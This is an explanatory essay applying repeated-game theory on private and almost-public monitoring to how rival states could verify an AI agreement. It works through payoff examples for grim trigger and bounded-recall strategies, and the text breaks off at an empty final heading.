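# Almost-public monitoring and what rival states can both see of each other's AI programs

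## Why does private intelligence strain cooperation?

Two states that agree to limit their AI programs must each judge whether the other is keeping the agreement. Both may see some of the evidence, such as an inspector's findings, but much of it will be secret. Each government receives intelligence reports, drawn from satellites, intercepted messages or informants, that the other cannot read. Economists who study repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, call this private monitoring. They have found that cooperation is harder to sustain under private monitoring than when both sides see the same evidence. Almost-public monitoring is an intermediate case in which each side has only its own evidence but is nearly certain that the other side's evidence matches it.

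So far the United States and China have agreed on talks rather than limits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would open a dialogue by November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) reported an agreement to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted in late November that neither side had explained how that promise would work. Any firmer agreement would raise the question of what each side can observe of the other's AI programs.

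The theory was developed for other problems. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lists cartels whose members secretly cut prices among the theory's main applications. No published work appears to apply almost-public monitoring to intelligence about AI, so its use here is an inference based on the similarity between a hidden price cut and a hidden training run.

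### An AI agreement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Under an AI agreement, a state cooperates by staying within the limits and defects by secretly exceeding them. The payoffs below come from *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006). Each cell lists State A's payoff first.

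| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **State A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

State A gains 1 by defecting whatever state B does, and the same holds for B. If they meet only once, both defect and get 0 instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) records that sceptics of AI agreements raise this temptation as an objection, arguing that a state would gain too much in the AI race by breaking its word. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an AI pause between a leading power and a follower, and ranks the outcomes in the same order: 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Both sets of numbers are illustrative.

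When the game repeats, a state that cheats today can lose tomorrow's cooperation. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 next period is worth 1.8 now, and a payoff of 2 in every period forever, starting now, is worth 20. δ can also represent the chance that the relationship lasts another period.

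Under grim trigger, the simplest threat, a state cooperates until the first bad signal and then defects forever. If each state could see the other's conduct without error, a state that cheated would get 3 once and nothing afterwards, while one that kept cooperating would get 2/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating would therefore be worthwhile whenever δ is at least 1/3.

### What each side can see

Governments seldom observe a rival that well. Instead they have a signal, meaning whatever a player observes about past conduct, and it may be wrong. Game theorists classify monitoring by how accurate the signals are and who sees them.

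Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what the others did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume this for most of their model of an AI race. Two developers watch each other's capabilities at every moment and can speed up or slow down in response. The developers are firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. When a developer can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deployment, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a developer that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

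Under public monitoring, every player sees the same signal and knows that the others saw it. If the signal can be wrong, economists call the monitoring imperfect. An AI example would be the verified pause that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Each side declares its computing capacity, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. If the inspectors give one report to both governments, it is a public signal, even if they have missed a hidden cluster of chips or mistaken a permitted one for a violation.

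Private monitoring means each player sees only its own signal. An informant's account of a secret training run is a private signal as long as it stays inside one government.

Gan's model does not cover private intelligence. It assumes that evidence of cheating takes the form of a "truthful public finding", which may come too late but is never false and is known to both governments. Under that assumption, fairly weak monitoring is enough. In the baseline example, a 32 percent chance of catching a secret advance within a 12-month window deters it. That figure does not apply to a finding that is mistaken or that only one government holds.

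### Why a shared bad signal works

Suppose that one public report comes out each period. It is good with probability p = 0.9 when both states cooperate and with probability q = 0.5 when one of them cheats. Let W be the total value of the agreement to an honest state under grim trigger. That state gets 2 now, and with probability p the agreement survives into the next period, so W = 2 + δpW, which gives W = 2/(1 − δp). Cheating adds 1 now but cuts the chance of survival from p to q, at a cost of δ(p − q)W. Setting the cost above the gain yields the condition that Mailath and Morris state:

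δ > 1/(3p − 2q)

With these numbers, δ must exceed 0.588, compared with 1/3 when monitoring is perfect. Noise also reduces the agreement's value to each side, from 20 to about 10.5 at δ = 0.9, because a false alarm ends cooperation after ten periods on average.

A public signal lets the two states do better than that, because they can coordinate when to stop punishing as well as when to start. They could both defect for two periods after a bad report and then return to cooperation. With the same p, q and δ, this milder threat still deters cheating and raises the agreement's value to about 17.

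Neither side cheats in equilibrium, so when a bad report arrives, both governments can work out that it is a false alarm. They still carry out the punishment and defect, because each knows that the other has read the same report and is about to defect, and a state that cooperates against a defector gets −1 instead of 0. Two periods later, similar reasoning leads both to cooperate again.

Economists call such an arrangement a perfect public equilibrium, meaning that players' strategies depend only on public signals and no player can gain by deviating, whatever has happened so far. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, explains that this works because public information is common knowledge. Everyone has it, knows that the others have it, and so on, so players can base a joint punishment on it. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of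 Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, apply the idea to firms that promise to share information about cyberattacks but are tempted to conceal their own breaches. A rating that every firm can see lets them make future cooperation depend on past honesty, even though the rating is sometimes wrong.

### Punishing alone

Each state might receive its own secret report instead of a shared one. If each report is right nine times in ten and the errors are independent, then while both states comply, both reports will be good 81 percent of the time and both will be bad 1 percent of the time. In the other 18 percent, only one government will see a bad report.

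Suppose that both governments follow grim trigger and that state A's first report is bad. A knows that B planned to cooperate, so the report must be a false alarm, as in the public case. But there A also knew that B had seen the same report, whereas here A puts the chance that B saw a bad report too at only 10 percent. If A punishes, B will most likely have seen nothing wrong. B's next report will then be bad with probability 0.9, and since B doesn't know about A's earlier report, A's move will look like an unprovoked breach. B then defects in turn, and A's later reports seem to confirm its original suspicion. A single error by one intelligence service has led both states to commit real violations, and each government's records show the other defecting first.

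A does better to keep cooperating after the bad report. At δ = 0.9, cooperating forever, whatever later reports show, is worth about 4.2 to A, while switching to permanent defection at this point is worth about 3.0.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) make the general argument in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. If a player is sure that its rival is cooperating and would punish a bad signal, it should ignore bad signals itself, because punishing would set off the rival's punishment. But the rival can follow this reasoning too, and if it expects the player to ignore bad signals, nothing deters it from cheating. So when the players' signal errors are independent, no equilibrium can combine certain compliance with prompt punishment.

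Better intelligence would not remove the difficulty. If each report were right 99 times in 100, with errors still independent, A would see fewer false alarms, but when it saw one, it would put the chance that B had also seen one at 1 percent instead of 10.

Ending a punishment is no easier than starting it. A state that goes back to cooperating must guess whether its rival is ready to do the same, and it gets −1 in each period it guesses wrong. *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Obara 1999) compares perfect and private monitoring for players who use either grim trigger or permanent defection. Under perfect monitoring, it is common knowledge after the first period whether everyone is still cooperating, but with private noise no player ever becomes certain that the others are following the same course. Kandori attributes the subject's mathematical complexity to this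 lack of common information.

### How much cooperation can survive

Cooperation is still possible. One remedy is to make each player's initial strategy uncertain. In Obara's equilibrium, each player usually begins with grim trigger but sometimes, at random, begins with permanent defection. A bad first signal may then come from a real defector, so it makes sense to react to it. Aoyagi and colleagues describe another solution, in which each player responds to bad signals by defecting with a probability that keeps the rival indifferent between cooperating and defecting at every point. Neither side then needs to guess what the other has seen.

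A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome in a repeated game. In *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2022) proved one for nearly all two-player games with private signals, if the range of possible signals is large enough. The result holds even if the players don't communicate.

Governments might not be able to carry out such strategies. Many of the known solutions require finely tuned randomisation, and Mailath and Morris consider it arguably implausible that players would randomise differently in situations that are worth the same to them. A cabinet, for example, seems unlikely to set exact odds for ignoring an alarming satellite photograph.

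People in laboratory experiments cooperate more under private monitoring than the theory might suggest. Aoyagi and colleagues had 206 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Some saw their partner's choices exactly. Others saw either public or private signals that were wrong 10 percent of the time. In the last four games of each session, participants cooperated 46 percent of the time under perfect monitoring, 58 percent under public monitoring and 46 percent under private monitoring. The difference between public and private was not statistically significant. The most common cooperative strategies under private monitoring were lenient, meaning that a single bad signal did not always lead to defection, but they were slower to forgive than those under public monitoring.

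This is evidence that private signals need not ruin cooperation, but it applies only partly to states. Participants were less tempted to cheat than in the table above, because cheating on a cooperator added about 36 percent of the gain from mutual cooperation, compared with 50 percent there. They earned only about $33 on average. They also saw the complete record of choices and signals after every game, which no intelligence service can count on.

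The shared report and the two secret ones had the same rate of false alarms, one in ten, but they differed in how often the two governments saw the same thing. Intelligence on AI probably falls between these extremes, since two states may photograph the same construction site and their analysts may make the same mistake about it. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 1999) showed that even a small private element can break coordination under some strategies but not others. How alike must the two sides' signals be before each government can safely act on its own report as if the other had read it too?

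## What makes private monitoring almost public?

Mailath and Morris define almost-public monitoring by comparing the two states' private reports with an imaginary public report. If the private reports are close enough to the public one, the states may be able to use strategies that work under public monitoring.

### Translating secret reports

The comparison starts from a benchmark game with public monitoring, where the signal might be an inspector's finding of "good" or "bad". The probability of each finding depends on what the two states did. Mailath and Morris write this probability as ρ(y | a), where y is the finding and a is the combination of actions, for example "A complies and B cheats".

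In the private game, each state receives its own reports, which may look nothing like an inspector's finding or the rival's reports. One government might work from photographs and the other from intercepted messages. So each state has a signaling function, which translates every report it could receive into "good", "bad" or nothing. Mailath and Morris's earlier version didn't need this step because its private signals came from the same list as the public ones.

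The private monitoring is ε-close to the benchmark, where ε is a small number, if two conditions hold for every combination of actions. One concerns frequencies. The probability that both states' reports translate into a given finding must be within ε of that finding's probability in the benchmark:

|Pr(both reports translate into y | a) − ρ(y | a)| ≤ ε

The other condition concerns beliefs. A state whose report translates into y must put a probability of at least 1 − ε on its rival's report translating into y as well:

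Pr(rival's report translates into y | a, own report) ≥ 1 − ε

For the whole game to count as almost public, payoffs must also be within ε of those in the benchmark.

The condition on beliefs applies to each report separately, so a high average is not enough. Suppose 95 of every 100 alarms in state A come from photographs that B nearly always has too, and the other five come from an informant B knows nothing about. Translating the informant's reports into "bad" would violate the condition, so A has to leave them untranslated.

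Mailath and Morris call a signal "uninterpretable" when the state that receives it cannot connect it to anything its rival has seen. An informant's tip may be clear to A's analysts and still be uninterpretable in this sense. The condition on frequencies keeps these signals rare. When there are two possible findings, both states' reports must translate into the same finding with probability at least 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.01, mismatched and uninterpretable reports together can make up no more than 2 percent of cases.

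A few uninterpretable reports do little harm. A state with an ordinary report puts a probability of at most ε on its rival holding an uninterpretable one, so the rival's response to such a report hardly matters. Mailath and Morris prove this for strategies that depend only on a fixed number of recent periods, if each player strictly prefers to follow them. But if much of a government's evidence has no counterpart in what its rival sees, its monitoring is not almost public.

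Closeness also helps only if the benchmark is informative. A translation that turned every report into "good" would satisfy both conditions, but the matching public finding would be "good" whatever the states did, so it would not deter anyone.

### Accuracy and agreement

Neither condition requires the reports to be accurate. The table compares two monitoring systems when both states comply with an agreement, so every "bad" report is a false alarm. In the first system, each state gets a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. In the second, the rate is 10 percent, but the two states usually make the same mistake.

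| While both states comply | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate for each state | 1% | 10% |
| Both see "bad" | 0.01% | 9% |
| Only A sees "bad" | 0.99% | 1% |
| Only B sees "bad" | 0.99% | 1% |
| Both see "good" | 98.01% | 89% |
| Chance that the rival saw "bad", for a state that saw "bad" | 1% | 90% |
| Chance that the rival saw "good", for a state that saw "good" | 99% | 98.9% |

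The two systems differ in what a state can infer from an alarm, although the two states' reports match about 98 percent of the time in both. When one state sees an alarm, the chance that its rival also sees one is again only 1 percent with independent errors, but 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, with shared errors. While both states comply, the system with shared errors meets both conditions at ε = 0.10. The system with independent errors would need an ε of 0.99, even though it produces a tenth as many false alarms.

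How much confidence a state needs before it punishes depends on the payoffs. Suppose both states follow grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma above, with δ = 0.9. State A has just seen a bad report and isn't sure whether B saw it. For simplicity, assume that all later reports are public, and that they are good 90 percent of the time when both comply and 50 percent when one cheats. If A defects from now on, it gets 0 if B saw the bad report and about 5.5 if B did not. If A carries on as if the report had never arrived, it gets about −1.8 if B saw it and 10.5 if B did not. Defecting is therefore better if A thinks the probability that B saw the report is above about 74 percent. A's confidence is above this threshold when errors are shared and far below it when they are independent.

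Almost-public monitoring therefore differs from almost-perfect monitoring, in which errors of any kind are rare. Mailath and Morris keep the public benchmark fixed as ε shrinks. In the system with shared errors, a smaller ε would mean fewer alarms that only one state sees, but the false-alarm rate would stay at about 10 percent.

Greater accuracy does not in itself make a state less confident that its rival saw the same signal. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a state that saw "bad" would also be 90 percent confident that its rival did too if both saw "bad" 0.9 percent of the time and each saw it alone 0.1 percent of the time. For confidence of at least 1 − ε, the alarms that a state sees alone can be at most a fraction ε of all its alarms, so as false alarms become rarer, unshared alarms must become rarer in proportion.

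### When a state cheats

The table covers only the case in which both states comply, but the definition must hold for every combination of actions. The other combinations matter even if nobody plans to cheat, because both states may defect as punishment after a shared alarm, and one may defect alone after an alarm that only one state sees. A state considering cheating also has to predict what both sides will see if it cheats.

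The system with shared errors could pass this wider test. Suppose that when one state cheats, both see "bad" 49 percent of the time, both see "good" 49 percent of the time, and each sees "bad" alone 1 percent of the time. Whichever report a state gets, it can be 98 percent sure that its rival's report matches. The system would also have to pass this check when both states cheat.

Ordinary intelligence about a rival is unlikely to count as almost-public monitoring. Mailath and Morris describe much of the theoretical literature as giving each player a signal of the other's action, with a small independent chance of error. If B cheats while A complies, A's report on B will probably be bad and B's report on A will probably be good. More accurate reports would make this mismatch more likely. No translation of the reports can make them agree, except one that gives every report the same meaning,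 which would make them useless.

The definition implies that monitoring is almost public only if a cheating state itself receives a signal that matches the evidence against it. If B hides a training cluster and A photographs it, B needs to be nearly certain that A has the photograph. Intelligence that A gathers without B's knowledge may help A decide what to do, but it makes the monitoring less public. That conclusion is an inference from the mathematics, since Mailath and Morris don't discuss intelligence services.

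### Evident events and common p-belief

The two conditions can be stated more briefly using an idea from *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989). An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. Mailath and Morris show that private monitoring is ε-close to a public benchmark exactly when, for each public signal, the event "everyone's report translates into this signal" is (1 − ε)-evident and has about the same probability as the signal has in the benchmark. So whenever both states see "bad", each is at least 1 − ε sure that the other has seen it.

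Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, call an event common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone is at least that sure that all the others do the same, and so on without end. If an event is evident, there is no need to check each level separately. For example, if "both saw bad" is 0.9-evident, each state is at least 90 percent sure of it whenever it happens. Since each state knows this about the event, each is also at least 90 percent sure that the other is at least 90 percent sure. The same reasoning applies at every further level, so the event is common 0.9-belief whenever it happens.

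Common knowledge is stronger than common p-belief because it leaves no room for doubt at any level. Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* why common p-belief can often replace it. If there are finitely many possible actions and each player strictly prefers to follow a plan when the payoffs are common knowledge, the plan still works when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. A plan that is only slightly better than the alternatives may need a p very close to 1.

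### The electronic mail game

Players can know a great deal about each other's knowledge without having common p-belief. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with two players who want to coordinate, only one of whom learns which of two games they are playing. In the usual telling, their computers automatically confirm each message, including each confirmation, but any message may get lost.

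Morris and Shin tell the same story with two generals on separate hilltops. Only one of them, the informed general, learns whether the enemy in the valley is prepared. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a prepared enemy, loses, say, 10. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. A general should therefore attack only if the chance of success is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent.

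In this example, the enemy is prepared 10 percent of the time, and each messenger goes missing 1 percent of the time. If the enemy is unprepared, the informed general sends a message, the other general confirms it, and they keep acknowledging each other's confirmations until a messenger fails to arrive.

If the uninformed general hears nothing, the chance that the enemy is prepared is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 percent, so this general does not attack. Suppose the informed general has sent the message but received no confirmation. Either the message got lost, which happens 1 percent of the time, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, which happens 0.99 percent of the time. It is slightly more likely that the message got lost, in which case the other general will not attack. So the informed general does not attack either.

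The uninformed general faces the same problem after confirming the first message and hearing nothing more. Either his confirmation was lost, in which case the informed general will not attack, or the reply to it was lost. The first case is again slightly more likely. The same argument applies however many messages arrive, so neither general ever attacks. On average, 99 messages arrive before one is lost. By then both generals know that the enemy is unprepared, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels. But each still thinks there is about a one-half chance that his last message was lost, so for any p of at least one half, it is never common p-belief that the enemy is unprepared.

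The generals would do better with fewer messages. Suppose the informed general sends one message and the other sends no confirmation. If the message arrives, the uninformed general is certain that the enemy is unprepared, and the informed general is 99 percent sure that the message got through. The message's arrival is therefore a 0.99-evident event, and both generals can attack when it happens. They succeed together in 89 percent of all cases, or 99 percent of those in which the enemy is unprepared. A shared alarm in an almost-public system works the same way.

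Real people might coordinate better than Rubinstein's players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* records his own remark that the result is counterintuitive, since most people would expect the players to coordinate after 17 messages. It also describes two ways to avoid the result. Binmore and Samuelson found that long chains of messages do not occur if sending them is costly, and that players ignore them if paying attention is costly. Lederman showed that players can coordinate after a few messages if one of them thinks it likely enough that the other is not perfectly rational. The game is better evidence about what counts as approximate common knowledge than about how two governments would behave.

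*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) shows that extra information can weaken common belief. Two people who know only that an event has a probability of 99 percent have common 0.99-belief in it. If each then receives some private information, arranged much as in the electronic mail game, the event is as likely as before but is never common p-belief for any p of at least one half. For two governments, this suggests that a new secret source could leave each better informed while weakening the confidence they share.

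Morris and Shin report that for any p below one half, an event that is likely enough in advance will usually be common p-belief, whatever private information people have. For instance, an event with a probability of 99 percent is common 0.4-belief at least 97 percent of the time. State A's break-even point of 74 percent is above one half, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Readings near a limit

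Small measurement errors can cause the same trouble as lost messages. Kajii and Morris consider two people who each see a number, with the second number falling at random within a small margin of the first. If the margin is zero, an event that rules out some stretch of the possible numbers is common p-belief whenever it is true. If the margin is tiny but positive, such an event is never common p-belief for p above one half.

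Applying this to an AI agreement is again an inference, but it implies that two states could measure the same thing very well and still fail the condition on beliefs. Suppose an agreement limits a site to 100 megawatts, and B's estimate of the site's power use is equally likely to fall anywhere within 5 megawatts of A's. If A's estimate is 101, there is only a 60 percent chance that B's is above 100. A could classify estimates between 100 and 104 as uninterpretable and count only higher ones as "bad". But if B did the same, the problem would recur at 104, because an estimate of 104.1 would leave A only 51 percent sure that B's was also above 104.

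A gap in the possible values would solve this problem. Lederman used a similar chain of small perceptual differences to argue that people never have common knowledge, even of the fact that a very tall mast is taller than a short one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Immerman replied that the chain breaks if people know that some of the heights in between do not occur. An agreement might create such a gap. If permitted sites never used more than 80 megawatts and any violation worth committing used at least 120, both states' estimates, each accurate to within 5 megawatts, would fall on the same side of the limit.

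Finely graded responses are also risky. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the generals want to meet on a street in peacetime, near the bar at one end in dry weather and near the restaurant at the other end in wet weather. One sees the weather, and the other has a very accurate forecast. Each wants to be as close as possible to the other, so each moves slightly toward where the other would be if the forecast were wrong. Each then adjusts to the other's adjustment, and the only stable outcome is to meet at the same spot whatever the weather. Near-certainty is enough to coordinate a choice between attacking and staying put, but not a choice along a continuous scale. Two governments that wanted to match their responses to an alarm would be safer with a few fixed steps than with a sliding scale.

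Closeness to public monitoring is measured one period at a time. If the states' reports match 98 percent of the time, independently in each period, the chance that their records are identical after 50 periods is only about 36 percent. The damage an old mismatch can do depends on how long the states' strategies keep reacting to it.

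## Which strategies survive small differences in signals?

A mismatch matters for longer when a strategy uses more of the past. Under grim trigger, a single bad report affects every later decision. A strategy with bounded recall depends only on a fixed number of the latest signals, so a mismatch eventually stops mattering. Mailath and Morris show that bounded-recall strategies can survive small differences between the two sides' signals and that hardly any other strategies of the usual kind can.

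The simplest bounded-recall strategy that can deter cheating is a one-period rule. Both states start by cooperating, then cooperate if the last report was good and defect if it was bad. As before, a report is good with probability p = 0.9 if both states comply and q = 0.5 if one cheats. Comparing this rule with grim trigger also requires the probability of a good report if both cheat, which is r = 0.2.

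### Two rules under public monitoring

As shown earlier, grim trigger deters cheating under public monitoring if δ exceeds 1/(3p − 2q), or 0.588. The value of r makes no difference, because reports no longer matter once both states are defecting for good.

The one-period rule has to meet two conditions, because its punishments can end. Let G be the amount by which the agreement is worth more to a state just after a good report than just after a bad one. After a good report both states cooperate and get 2, and after a bad one both defect and get 0. Cooperation also makes the next report more likely to be good, by p − r, so part of the gap carries over:

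G = 2 + δ(p − r)G, which gives G = 2/(1 − δ(p − r))

A state that cheats after a good report gains 1 but lowers the chance of another good report from p to q. The rule deters this if δ(p − q)G is more than 1, which works out as

δ > 1/(3p − 2q − r) = 0.667

The states must also be willing to punish. If a state cooperates after a bad report, while its rival defects, it gets −1 instead of 0. In return, it raises the chance that the next report will be good from r to q. It will go through with the punishment only if δ(q − r)G is less than 1, or

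δ < 1/(p + 2q − 3r) = 0.769

Mailath (2005), in *Repeated Games*, gives both limits. Patience usually helps cooperation, but a very patient state cares so much about getting back to cooperation that it would rather give up some payoff now for a better chance of a good report than sit out the punishment. At δ = 0.9, G is about 5.4, so raising the chance of a good report by 30 percentage points is worth about 1.46 to the state and lowers its current payoff by 1. Both states would make the same choice, so a bad report would no longer lead to punishment. Grim trigger has no upper limit because nothing a state does can restore cooperation.

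| | Grim trigger | One-period rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it depends on | All past reports | The last report |
| Works under public monitoring if | δ is above 0.588 | δ is between 0.667 and 0.769 |
| Average payoff per period at δ = 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Survives a small private element in the reports | No | Yes |

At δ = 0.7 both rules work. Full cooperation without any false alarms would give a payoff of 2 per period. The one-period rule gives a slightly higher payoff than grim trigger because a false alarm doesn't end cooperation permanently.

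### Why the one-period rule survives

The main positive result of Mailath and Morris concerns strict perfect public equilibria, in which each player strictly prefers to follow the strategy after every public history. If such an equilibrium has bounded recall, and every public signal can occur whatever the players do, then for some ε above zero the same strategy is an equilibrium in every private-monitoring game that is ε-close to the public one. Each player applies the strategy to its own translated reports. If some reports have no translation, there is still an equilibrium in which players follow the strategy whenever all the reports it depends on can be translated. A small enough ε also keeps payoffs as close as desired to those under public monitoring.

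The one-period rule shows why this works. State A needs to know only whether B's last report matched its own. By the definition of closeness, A is at least 1 − ε sure that the reports matched, whatever happened in earlier periods. If A strictly prefers to follow the rule when it is certain of a match, it still prefers to when it is nearly certain.

In this example, the one-period rule can work even when each state is quite unsure what the other saw. At δ = 0.7, A should cooperate after a good report if it is at least 64 percent sure that B's report was also good. After a bad report, A should defect if it is at least 36 percent sure that B's was also bad. In the shared-errors system described earlier, each state is always at least 90 percent sure that the reports match, provided that they agree equally often when both states cheat. The rule is therefore an equilibrium there, even though a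 state's rival doesn't see one in ten of the alarms that the state sees while both comply. The average payoff is 1.72, compared with 1.73 under public monitoring.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this much room in general. As δ approaches either end of the range from 0.667 to 0.769, one of the two preferences becomes so weak that A needs to be almost certain of what B saw. Rules with longer memories are also more demanding. If a rule depends on the last ten reports, all ten have to match, and later reports may change A's beliefs about what B saw earlier.

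### Why grim trigger fails

Under grim trigger, A has to judge whether B has ever seen a bad report. Suppose both states have been cooperating and A gets a bad report. Monitoring is almost public, so A is 99 percent sure that B saw a bad report too, and it starts defecting, as the strategy requires.

If A's next report is good, A has some reason to reconsider. While A is defecting, a good report has a probability of 0.5 if B is still cooperating and 0.2 if B is defecting. By Bayes' rule, each good report multiplies the odds that B is still cooperating by q/r = 2.5. The table ignores the small chance of further mismatches.

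| Good reports since A began to defect | A's probability that B is still cooperating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 71% |

If we treat later reports as public, then at δ = 0.7 A does better by returning to cooperation once this probability passes about 66 percent, which happens after six good reports. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is only 26 percent, which takes four good reports. Grim trigger requires A to keep defecting anyway, so it is not an equilibrium.

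Closer monitoring only lengthens the run of good reports needed. If A's initial doubt were one in a million, sixteen good reports would be enough at δ = 0.7. However small the doubt, some run of good reports is long enough, so Mailath and Morris find that grim trigger fails in every game close to the public one if q is greater than r.

These histories are rare. After an alarm with a 1 percent doubt, the chance that A's next six reports are all good is about 1 in 4,500. A government that followed grim trigger regardless would lose very little on average, so in this example the failure comes more from the exact definition of equilibrium than from any likely event. Mailath and Morris considered fixing it by changing what A does after those few histories, but found that such a change seems to require further changes elsewhere, until the strategy no longer resembles the public one.

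With only two possible reports, grim trigger does survive if r is at least as large as q, meaning that a good report is at least as likely when both states cheat as when only one does. That seems unlikely for inspections of AI programs, since a second violation would normally give inspectors more to find. Even if this condition holds, Mailath notes, a state that mistakenly kept cooperating after a bad report would not want to start punishing later if it then saw a long run of good ones.

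More detailed reports can also bring the problem back. Mailath and Morris give an example in which q is less than r but A receives two kinds of good report, one of which is more likely if B is cooperating. A long enough run of reports of that kind convinces A that B never saw the alarm. Intelligence reports usually contain more than a verdict, so this case may be closer to what governments face. A single detailed report might shift A's opinion as much as several that give only a verdict.

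### More forgiving triggers

Grim trigger has another weakness, even under public monitoring. False alarms are certain to happen eventually, and more patient states care more about the endless defection that follows. The payoff from grim trigger, averaged over time, therefore goes to zero as δ approaches 1 (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, 2024). In this example it falls from 1.62 at δ = 0.7 to 1.05 at 0.9 and 0.18 at 0.99.

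Mailath and Morris show that the obvious remedy, allowing one bad report and defecting forever only after the second, never survives private monitoring. Suppose A has seen only good reports for a long time and then sees a bad one. A is supposed to keep cooperating, since this is its first. But over that time B has probably seen a bad report that A missed. If B also saw the latest one, that was its second and it is about to defect. At the mismatch rate of the shared-errors system, once A has seen about 90 good reports, B is more likely to have already seen exactly one bad report than none.

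In another version, a state stops cooperating only after two bad reports in a row. This version survives only if q is no greater than r and p(1 − p) is at least q(1 − q). The second condition comes from a history of alternating good and bad reports, in which A keeps cooperating but must judge whether B is too. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and q(1 − q) is 0.25, so alternating reports are evidence that B is defecting. The example also fails the first condition, because q is greater than r.

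### The converse

The 2006 paper by Mailath and Morris generalises these failures. It covers strategies that need only a finite number of modes. Grim trigger, for example, has two, cooperating and punishing. Each report either keeps a player in its current mode or moves it to another.

Roughly, such a strategy is "separating" if some endless sequence of reports would keep two players who start in different modes out of step forever, and would have them choose different actions again and again. Under grim trigger, an endless run of good reports has this effect, because a cooperating player keeps cooperating and a punishing player keeps punishing. Bounded recall rules this out, because once both players have seen the same reports for long enough, they must be in the same mode.

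The theorem also requires at least one player's private reports to be "rich". For example, some of the reports that translate into "good" must be more typical of a cooperating rival, and others of a defecting one. The same must be true of the reports that translate into "bad". Every kind of mismatch must also be possible, however unlikely. Under these conditions, a separating strategy that is a strict equilibrium with finitely many modes fails in every private-monitoring game close enough to the public one, even if every report can be translated.

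The proof needs a long run of reports to make a player doubt that its rival is in the same mode. Over a long run, monitoring has to be very close to public for the player to be confident about how its rival's mode is changing. But monitoring that is closer to public also makes the initial doubt smaller, so an even longer run is needed. Mailath and Morris avoid this circularity by repeating a fixed cycle of reports. Each round returns the players to the modes they started in and raises the odds of a mismatch by at least a certain factor, so the required closeness does not depend on how small the initial doubt was.

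Some strategies have unbounded recall but are not separating, because the modes that stay apart prescribe the same action most of the time. The converse does not cover these strategies. The one example that Mailath and Morris describe is also fragile, and they know of no robust one. The theorem shows only that the states cannot keep a particular public strategy and apply it to their private reports. It does not rule out cooperation, and it does not cover strategies that involve randomising.

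The two theorems together favor AI agreements with rules that let old evidence expire. An agreement in which each round of reports determined only the next round's response would have bounded recall, unlike one that ended for good after a single violation or one in which governments kept a running count of suspicious reports. This inference assumes that reports arrive in regular rounds and that the two sides' reports nearly always match.

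### Punishing after a delay

A strategy with a short punishment does not necessarily have bounded recall. The two-period punishment described earlier is a separating strategy. If every report is bad, each state repeats a cycle of cooperating for one period and defecting for two. Two states that begin a run of bad reports at different points in this cycle stay at different points for as long as the run lasts, because reports during the punishment have no effect. By the converse, this strategy fails when one side's reports are rich.

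That loss matters because, at δ = 0.9, the two-period punishment makes the agreement worth about 17 to each side, compared with 10.5 under grim trigger. The states are also too patient for the one-period rule.

It can be replaced with a rule that has bounded recall. Sekiguchi (1997), whose work Mailath and Morris describe, studied a private-monitoring equilibrium that breaks down when players are too patient. He solved this by treating the repeated game as several separate games played in turn. With three games, for example, the first is played in periods 1, 4, 7 and so on. Each game is then played only every three periods, so the discount factor within it falls to δ³.

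The same device works for the one-period rule. Suppose each state cooperates if the report from three periods ago was good and defects if it was bad. At δ = 0.9, δ³ is 0.729, which lies between the limits of 0.667 and 0.769. The agreement is then worth about 17.0 to each side, almost the same as under the two-period punishment, but this rule has bounded recall, so it survives in every sufficiently close game.

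For any δ above about 0.87, some delay will bring the one-period rule within its limits. But the more patient the states are, the longer the delay must be. At δ = 0.99, it must be at least 27 periods. With monthly reports, a government would have to respond today to evidence from more than two years ago and ignore everything since.

### Folk theorems with short memories

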